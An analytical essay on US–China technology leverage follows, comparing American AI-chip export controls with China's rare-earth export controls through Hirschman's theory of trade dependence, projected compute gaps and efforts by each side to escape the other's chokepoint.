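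Chips that a Chinese company has already bought also keep working after a ban, and Washington cannot easily take them back, so its leverage over the company grows only as those chips age. The owner of a data centre can cut off rented compute within hours and may be able to see how much computing each customer does. For a government that wants influence, letting American cloud providers rent compute to Chinese companies would therefore make more sense than allowing chip sales, although the rented compute would still help those companies train better models while they had access.

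Hirschman expected merchants in the dependent country to press their government to keep the trade going. Alibaba and other Chinese companies have wanted Nvidia's chips enough to seek them through foreign data centres. Yet they did not win the argument in Beijing over the H20 or the H200, and some have a stake in domestic chips, including Alibaba, which makes its own. The most effective lobbying for the trade has been in Washington. The Associated Press linked the H200 approval to Nvidia chief executive Jensen Huang's close relationship with Trump. Nvidia looks more like Hirschman's "commercial fifth column" than any Chinese company does, although it is lobbying to keep selling, and its own government would have to make the threats to cut off supply.

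The terms of US chip sales have also been poor for building dependence. Germany offered Balkan farmers high prices and purchases they could count on for years. The United States has changed what it will sell several times since 2022, and it added a 25% tariff to the H200. A Chinese company planning its next three years of computing would be unwise to rely on that supply, even if Beijing allowed it to.

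The resemblance is closer on local industry. Germany resisted the growth of Balkan factories that would have made its own goods less necessary, and the United States restricts the tools China needs to make advanced chips. Under Hirschman's theory, people who favor selling chips for influence should also favor tight limits on tools, since the chips give more leverage if China cannot make its own. Many who would deny China chips also want tighter tool controls, because of the supply effect. McGuire expects Congress to pass the MATCH Act by the end of 2026. It would ban exports to China of all ASML's immersion lithography machines, the most advanced chipmaking tools China can still buy. But limits on tools also give Beijing a strong reason to build an industry that doesn't need them, and China has far more money and engineers for this than Romania or Bulgaria had.

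### Whether chips have won any concessions

There is no public evidence that either selling chips to China or refusing to sell them has won a political concession. After Washington allowed H20 sales again in July 2025, Beijing discouraged purchases and in October announced sweeping export controls on rare earths. The H200 offer produced few sales and no visible favours in return. When Trump visited Beijing in 2026, the US trade representative said that chip controls were not on the agenda, Blockport reports. The closest thing to a concession is the hotline for AI incidents that the two governments agreed on that September, which Amodei welcomed, but both sides benefit from a hotline and nothing links it to chips.

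It is too early to judge the November rule. Denial could in principle produce influence later, because a government can offer to restore what it has taken away. This seems to have worked with Iran, which badly wanted its banks back on SWIFT. But Beijing turned down legal H200s when Washington offered them, which suggests that it would not concede much to get them back. It might concede more for frontier chips or the tools to make them, but advocates of denial are least willing to trade those.

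### Estimates of the compute gap

Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (2 December 2026) models how each policy would change the gap between the compute installed in the United States and the compute available to Chinese firms, including what they rent abroad. In the transactional scenario, Washington lets Chinese firms rent compute through large American cloud companies. In the strict scenario, it enforces its limits on remote access and smuggling and withdraws the H200 licences. Each scenario has two outcomes, depending on how fast Chinese chip production grows.

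| Policy | Gap in 2027 | Gap in 2030 if Chinese output grows slowly | Gap in 2030 if Chinese output grows fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transactional | 7x | 5x | 3x |
| Strict enforcement | 12x | 17x | 5x |

These are model estimates, and the 2030 figures depend heavily on the assumption about Chinese factories. The near-term effect is clearer. Rhodium Group estimates that strict enforcement would widen the 2027 gap between American and Chinese compute from 6x to 12x. If the American total stays the same, this implies that about half the compute Chinese firms would otherwise have that year comes from sources Washington could cut off.

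The figures for 2030 look very different partly because they are expressed as ratios. A gap of 17x means that Chinese firms have about 6% as much compute as the United States, a gap of 5x means 20%, and a gap of 3x means 33%. Whether strict enforcement widens the gap from 3x to 5x or from 5x to 17x, it reduces Chinese firms' compute by roughly the same amount, equal to 13 or 14% of the American total. The ratio changes more in the second case because Chinese firms have less compute to begin with.

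Advocates of selling would object that the two columns are not independent, because denying China chips would speed up Chinese production. If strict enforcement did turn slow growth into fast growth, the gap in 2030 would be 5x, the same as under the transactional policy with slow growth. For denial to leave the United States with a smaller lead in 2030 than selling would, it would have to push Chinese output beyond Rhodium Group's optimistic case. The case for selling therefore has to rest on revenue and influence, or on what Chinese factories might do after 2030. Rhodium Group thinks a muddle between the two policies is most likely, partly because Washington fears Chinese retaliation.

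### The five newly licensed countries

Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand are closer to Bulgaria's position than China is. None of them makes advanced AI chips or has a home market that could support a rival to Nvidia. According to Phenomenal World, poorer countries in such a trade get leased access to AI platforms, without the transfer of skills that once helped China build its own industry. As businesses and public services come to depend on those platforms, replacing them gets more expensive.

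Washington has also told these countries not to tolerate evasion. The Bureau of Industry and Security says it will watch for governments that do, and may respond with import restrictions, tighter chip licensing or a lower status in the US export control system. Import restrictions could hurt industries that have nothing to do with AI, so this is the kind of combined threat that Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger describe. The United States has made no comparably direct demand of China in return for chips.

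The rule began to affect business in the region before any government there had to respond. Nanos and colleagues cite reports that Nvidia had asked the firms that build its AI servers to stop sending them to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, and that banks had frozen loans for data centre projects there. Data centre operators with Chinese tenants were reportedly trying to sell their Nvidia chips. American companies can still send advanced chips to their own data centres in all five countries without a licence if the exporters meet reporting requirements. A Malaysian bank that needs compute may therefore find it easier to rent from an American cloud company than from a Malaysian one, which would deepen dependence on the United States.

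The comparison with Bulgaria has limits. Bulgaria depended on Germany as a buyer and could not quickly find another for more than half its exports, whereas the five countries depend on the United States as a supplier of one product. Some of their companies also earn money by serving Chinese customers. Huawei would like to supply the five countries, though China does not yet make enough advanced chips for its own needs. Their data centre operators that already provide large amounts of compute to Chinese companies have until 17 February 2027 to obtain a licence to continue. If they continue without one, they may face restrictions on future chip supplies.

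## China's rare-earth controls and its drive for home-made chips

China has ways to respond to American pressure that Bulgaria did not have against Germany. It refines most of the world's rare earths, a group of 17 metals that foreign factories need and can buy almost nowhere else. In 2025 it began to restrict their export in response to American tariffs and technology controls. It is also building a chip industry that could one day let it do without Nvidia's chips.

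### Why refining matters more than mining

The International Energy Agency attributes about 95% of rare-earth consumption by value to permanent magnets. Neodymium and praseodymium, alloyed with iron and boron, make some of the strongest of these magnets, and small amounts of dysprosium or terbium keep them working at high temperatures. The magnets turn hard drives and cooling fans in data centres and move silicon wafers inside lithography machines. Yttrium, another rare earth, shields jet engine parts from heat and lines the chambers where chipmakers etch circuits. *From Industrial Policy to Coercion* cites US military figures of about 920 pounds of rare-earth materials in an F-35 fighter and 9,200 pounds in a Virginia-class submarine.

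Rare earths are fairly plentiful in the earth's crust, but they occur mixed together and are so chemically alike that they are hard to separate. Many of the ores also contain uranium or thorium, and few countries have the means to handle radioactive waste from refining. In 2024, according to the IEA, China mined 60% of the world's magnet rare earths, refined 91% of them and made 94% of sintered magnets, the kind in most high-performance motors, up from about 50% of those magnets in 2005.

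A new mine in Australia or California gives a country little independence from China if the ore still has to go there for separation. In late 2025, only Malaysia, the United States and Estonia had industrial-scale rare-earth refineries outside China, according to the IEA's *With new export controls on critical minerals, supply concentration risks become reality* (2025). A country that refines its own oxides must still turn them into metal and then into magnets, and the IEA considers magnet-making the main bottleneck for new suppliers.

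### From the April rules to the truce

China first used this position in September 2010, when its customs halted rare-earth shipments to Japan after Japan's coast guard detained a Chinese trawler captain near disputed islands. Japan bought close to 90% of its rare earths from China. Rare-earth prices rose about tenfold over the next year.

On 4 April 2025, in retaliation for new American tariffs, Beijing began requiring licences for exports of seven heavy rare earths and the magnets that contain them. Exports fell sharply for two months, and some carmakers in the United States and Europe cut production or closed plants for a time. Beijing then granted enough licences for trade to recover, but European prices for some of the metals reached six times the Chinese level.

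On 29 September the United States tightened its own controls with the Affiliates Rule, which extended restrictions on blacklisted companies to firms at least half owned by them. Ten days later China announced much wider controls. It added five more elements, including holmium, which magnet makers had begun to use in place of the metals restricted in April. It also restricted the rare-earth refining equipment that new foreign refineries would need.

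The October rules also covered foreign-made goods, much as the US foreign direct product rule does for chips. From 1 December, a German factory would have needed a Chinese licence to sell a motor if Chinese rare earths made up more than 0.1% of the motor's value, or if the motor's maker had used Chinese rare-earth technology. The IEA reads the rule as covering even sales within Germany. A similar US rule covers foreign goods with American content, but for most destinations it applies only when that content exceeds 25% of the goods' value.

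Beijing could cut off a magnet maker that broke its rule, much as Washington could cut off a chip factory, but it would have trouble tracing Chinese material that makes up a tenth of a percent of a car or a lithography machine. Licence applications might help, since officials can see from them who buys what. According to *From Industrial Policy to Coercion*, Beijing used its licensing system in 2025 to map its rivals' defence industries, which is close to Farrell and Newman's panopticon effect.

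Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to a truce in South Korea at the end of October. Bloomberg's *China Formalizes Rare Earth Curbs Suspension After Trade Truce* (2025) reported that China suspended the October controls until 10 November 2026. China also suspended a ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. The United States suspended the Affiliates Rule for a year, according to the law firm Pillsbury. According to the White House account in Fortune (2025), the United States also dropped a threatened 100% tariff and extended its pause on some other tariffs.

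Beijing kept the April licensing rules, which had caused the shortages. It gave up rules that were only weeks old, many of which had not yet taken effect, while Washington gave up a technology control already in force. No one has won a comparable concession with AI chips. But the tariffs were part of the same bargain, so it is unclear how much of the result came from rare earths.

### The Beijing summit and the November chip rule

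When Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, the White House reported that China would "address U.S. concerns" about shortages of yttrium, scandium, neodymium and indium. This was weaker than the promise Washington had described after the 2025 truce, that China would "effectively eliminate" its controls. Benchmark Mineral Intelligence's *China's rare earth export controls show little sign of easing* takes the change as a sign that Washington now accepts the licensing system. Henry Sanderson of the Royal United Services Institute told S&P Global (2026) that the list was "curious", because neodymium had not been among the metals China restricted in April 2025. The two governments also set up boards on trade and investment.

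On 9 November, China extended its suspension of the October 2025 controls by two months, to 10 January 2027, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). A week later, the US Commerce Department issued its rule on remote access. China's foreign ministry called the rule economic coercion, according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). Its commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if the United States persisted, Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026) reported.

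No such countermeasures had been reported by early December. EconoTimes' *Trump-Xi-Putin Shenzhen Summit Leaves Tariffs And Chip Controls Unresolved* (2026) found no new agreement on rare earths or technology after the leaders met on 19 November. Five days later China extended its other suspension, on gallium, germanium and antimony, to 27 January, according to Xinhua's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026). The threat of a rare-earth cut-off had not stopped Washington from issuing the chip rule. But the short extensions let Beijing raise the question again in talks within weeks, and it may be saving its response for them.

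Japan has had no truce. In January 2026 China tightened controls on exports to Japan after Prime Minister Takaichi said that Japanese forces could intervene if China attacked Taiwan. EconoTimes' *China Defends Japan Export Curbs Amid Yttrium Shortage Warning* (2026), citing the Financial Times, reports that by October Japanese officials were warning that a yttrium shortage could disrupt car, chip and defence production within months. They sought American help to persuade Beijing to relent. After nine months the pressure had caused hardship but had not ended the dispute, as Hirschman came to expect when people feel their independence is at stake.

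### Home-made chips

Beijing's reluctance to let companies buy the H20 and H200 makes sense as industrial policy, because it sends their orders to Huawei and other domestic suppliers. Rhodium Group describes Beijing as trying to forgo American chips to drive self-reliance. Chinese AI developers bear much of the burden of this policy.

Alvin Camba, a fellow at the Atlantic Council, reports in *The Burn and the Choke* (2026) that Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent postponed major training runs because they lacked good processors. Camba rates Chinese chips below even the slower chips that American companies are allowed to sell to China. Even so, DeepSeek adapted its V4 model to run on Huawei's chips.

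Rhodium Group's projections indirectly indicate how much China can make. Under strict enforcement, Chinese firms would have about a twelfth of the American total in 2027. That figure includes Nvidia chips already in China, so Chinese-made chips would account for less. The forecast for 2030 varies more than threefold depending on what Chinese factories can do.

The factories' main difficulty is equipment. They cannot buy ASML's extreme ultraviolet machines, so they print fine circuits on older machines by exposing the same layer several times, which takes longer and spoils more chips. AI processors also need stacks of very fast memory, which the United States has restricted since December 2024. American and allied firms make about 90% of the world's chipmaking equipment, by Camba's figures, so China has to replace many suppliers besides ASML.

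China has also started to protect its own AI technology. In October 2026 it proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some used in models, agents and computing clusters, as AsiaOne reported in *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*.

### How each side tries to escape

The economist Barry Eichengreen argues in *Barry Eichengreen explains why a book published in 1945* that Hirschman's framework would lead one to expect all this. Countries under pressure from another's influence effect will turn to their own supply effects by building up stocks, buying from friendly countries and producing more at home. Both China and the United States have done so. Eichengreen stretches the term "supply effect" somewhat, since Hirschman's supply effect came from trade and a chip made in Shanghai for a Chinese buyer involves none. But he is right about which way governments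 have moved.

He also observes that Hirschman wrote little about retaliation, because Germany's partners were so much weaker than Germany. China answered the Affiliates Rule in ten days. But a country can retaliate without being its opponent's equal. In Bhattathiripad and Veetil's model, China would lose more than twice as large a share of its economic activity as the United States if their trade stopped, yet Washington suspended its rule. China needed only one product that American factories could not replace in time. Romania had similar leverage in the 1930s, because it sold Germany oil that Germany badly needed. Romania's military weakness probably deterred it from using that leverage more than the size of its economy did.

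The evidence gives less support to Hirschman's later idea that the dependent side works harder to escape than the dominant side works to keep it dependent. China fits the idea fairly well, since it depends on foreign chips and is working hard to replace them. But for years the countries that depended on Chinese rare earths did little to escape. *From Industrial Policy to Coercion* cites an estimate that China, the dominant side in this case, invested about $57 billion in critical minerals between 2000 and 2021, while the United States and Europe together committed about $2 billion.

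Bulgaria sold more than half its exports to Germany, and this was central to its politics. American manufacturers spent little on rare earths and could get them cheaply and reliably from China, so few officials had reason to think about them until deliveries stopped. Japan, which had lost its supply in 2010, cut its total rare-earth demand by 30%, according to the IEA. A cutoff, or a credible threat of one, seems to draw more attention than dependence itself.

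Since 2025, the United States has been trying much harder to reduce its dependence on Chinese rare earths. The Defense Department took a stake of about 15% in MP Materials, which runs the country's only rare-earth mine, and guaranteed it at least $110 per kilogram of neodymium-praseodymium for ten years. The guarantee matters because lenders need to know what a refinery will earn after it opens. *Can price floors fund rare earth projects beyond China?* (2026) reports that yttrium oxide sold for about $1,650 per kilogram in North America in November 2026 and about $9 in China. That gap could close before a new plant makes its first delivery. From January 2027, US law will also bar the military from buying the main types of rare-earth magnet if any stage of their production took place in China.

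Pax Silica, Washington's diplomatic effort, brings together countries that want AI supply chains, from minerals onward, that do not depend on China. Jacob Helberg, the US undersecretary of state for economic affairs, leads it, and its members met in Washington in June 2026. Helberg told the South China Morning Post that China's export controls had put American allies "on alert" (Seth, 2026, *Can the US and its allies break China's grip on rare earths*). Cooperation makes sense because few countries have all three of the ore, the refining skills and the customers. Also in June 2026, the G7 countries agreed that by 2030 no single outside country should control more than 60% of their supply of rare earths and magnets, according to BOFIT (2026), the Bank of Finland's research institute on emerging economies.

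China has interfered with its customers' efforts to stop relying on it. Also in June, it put ten American companies on its export control list, including MP Materials and the refiner USA Rare Earth. Like the American limits on chipmaking tools and Germany's resistance to factories in the Balkans, the listings target the other side's ability to produce for itself. Hirschman described a dominant power that pays little attention to the countries that depend on it, but neither China nor the United States seems to fit that description.

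### Which chokepoint will last longer

Camba argues that rare-earth leverage "burns out" with use, while chip controls remain effective. When China restricts rare earths, prices jump, governments intervene and investors fund previously unprofitable mines and refineries. Western companies developed the refining methods decades ago and can build on them again. With chips, by the time a Chinese factory can match one American generation, Nvidia and its suppliers are selling the next. He adds that Chinese purchases of weaker American chips help pay for that progress, and that chip controls can be precise, whereas a rare-earth ban also raises prices for China's own manufacturers.

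The last two points have not held up well. Beijing has largely refused the weaker chips, so they bring in little revenue. And prices have risen far more outside China than inside it, as the yttrium figures show. Camba's evidence for harm at home is a 40% rise in the Chinese price of neodymium-praseodymium in August 2025, but China had not restricted either metal that April. Beijing has also managed to single out Japan and individual American companies. Camba also relied on an estimate that smugglers brought about 140,000 advanced chips into China in 2024. The 1.5 gigawatts of restricted chips that Nanos and colleagues later counted would amount to several times that number, so more chips are getting past the American chokepoint than he supposed.

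His central claim, that China's position will weaken with time, is stronger, but he expects this to happen too soon. He thinks new projects could weaken it significantly by the early 2030s. According to *From Industrial Policy to Coercion*, most of them will reach scale only around 2035. New mines take an average of about eight years to develop. The IEA estimates that in 2035 existing operations outside China, including their planned expansions, will provide about half the mining, a quarter of the refining and well under a fifth of the magnet production needed to meet demand outside China. Closing the gap would cost about $60 billion over a decade. The G7 target for 2030 therefore looks very ambitious, particularly for magnets.

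The IEA's *Supply concentration, export restrictions and declining investment* adds that investors still favour mines. If every planned project succeeds, refineries outside China will be able to handle about two thirds of the ore those mines produce in 2035, and magnet plants about a third. Refiners also wait for equipment, some of which can take several years to arrive because few companies outside China make it.

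No comparable date exists for Chinese chips. Even in Rhodium Group's fast case, Chinese firms have compute equal to a fifth of America's in 2030, which falls well short of replacing the tools used to make the best chips. Camba may therefore be right that the American chokepoint will outlast the Chinese one, but both could easily last into the 2030s. China's threat is more urgent in a short crisis, even if it fades first, because a missing magnet can stop a car factory within weeks, while a company that loses access to new Nvidia chips can keep using the ones it has.

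Stockpiles could weaken that threat sooner than new mines could. The IEA estimates that storing a year's worth of exposed imports for all countries outside China would have a net cost of around $200 million, while full enforcement of the October rules would put $6.5 trillion of yearly production at risk. Rare-earth oxides keep their value in storage better than AI chips, which newer models soon surpass. Hyundai and Kia already hold about a year's supply for their electric and hybrid cars, and the US military has enough to cover some of its production for several months. But most of the material for any larger stockpile would have to come from China, and Beijing decides how much to license.
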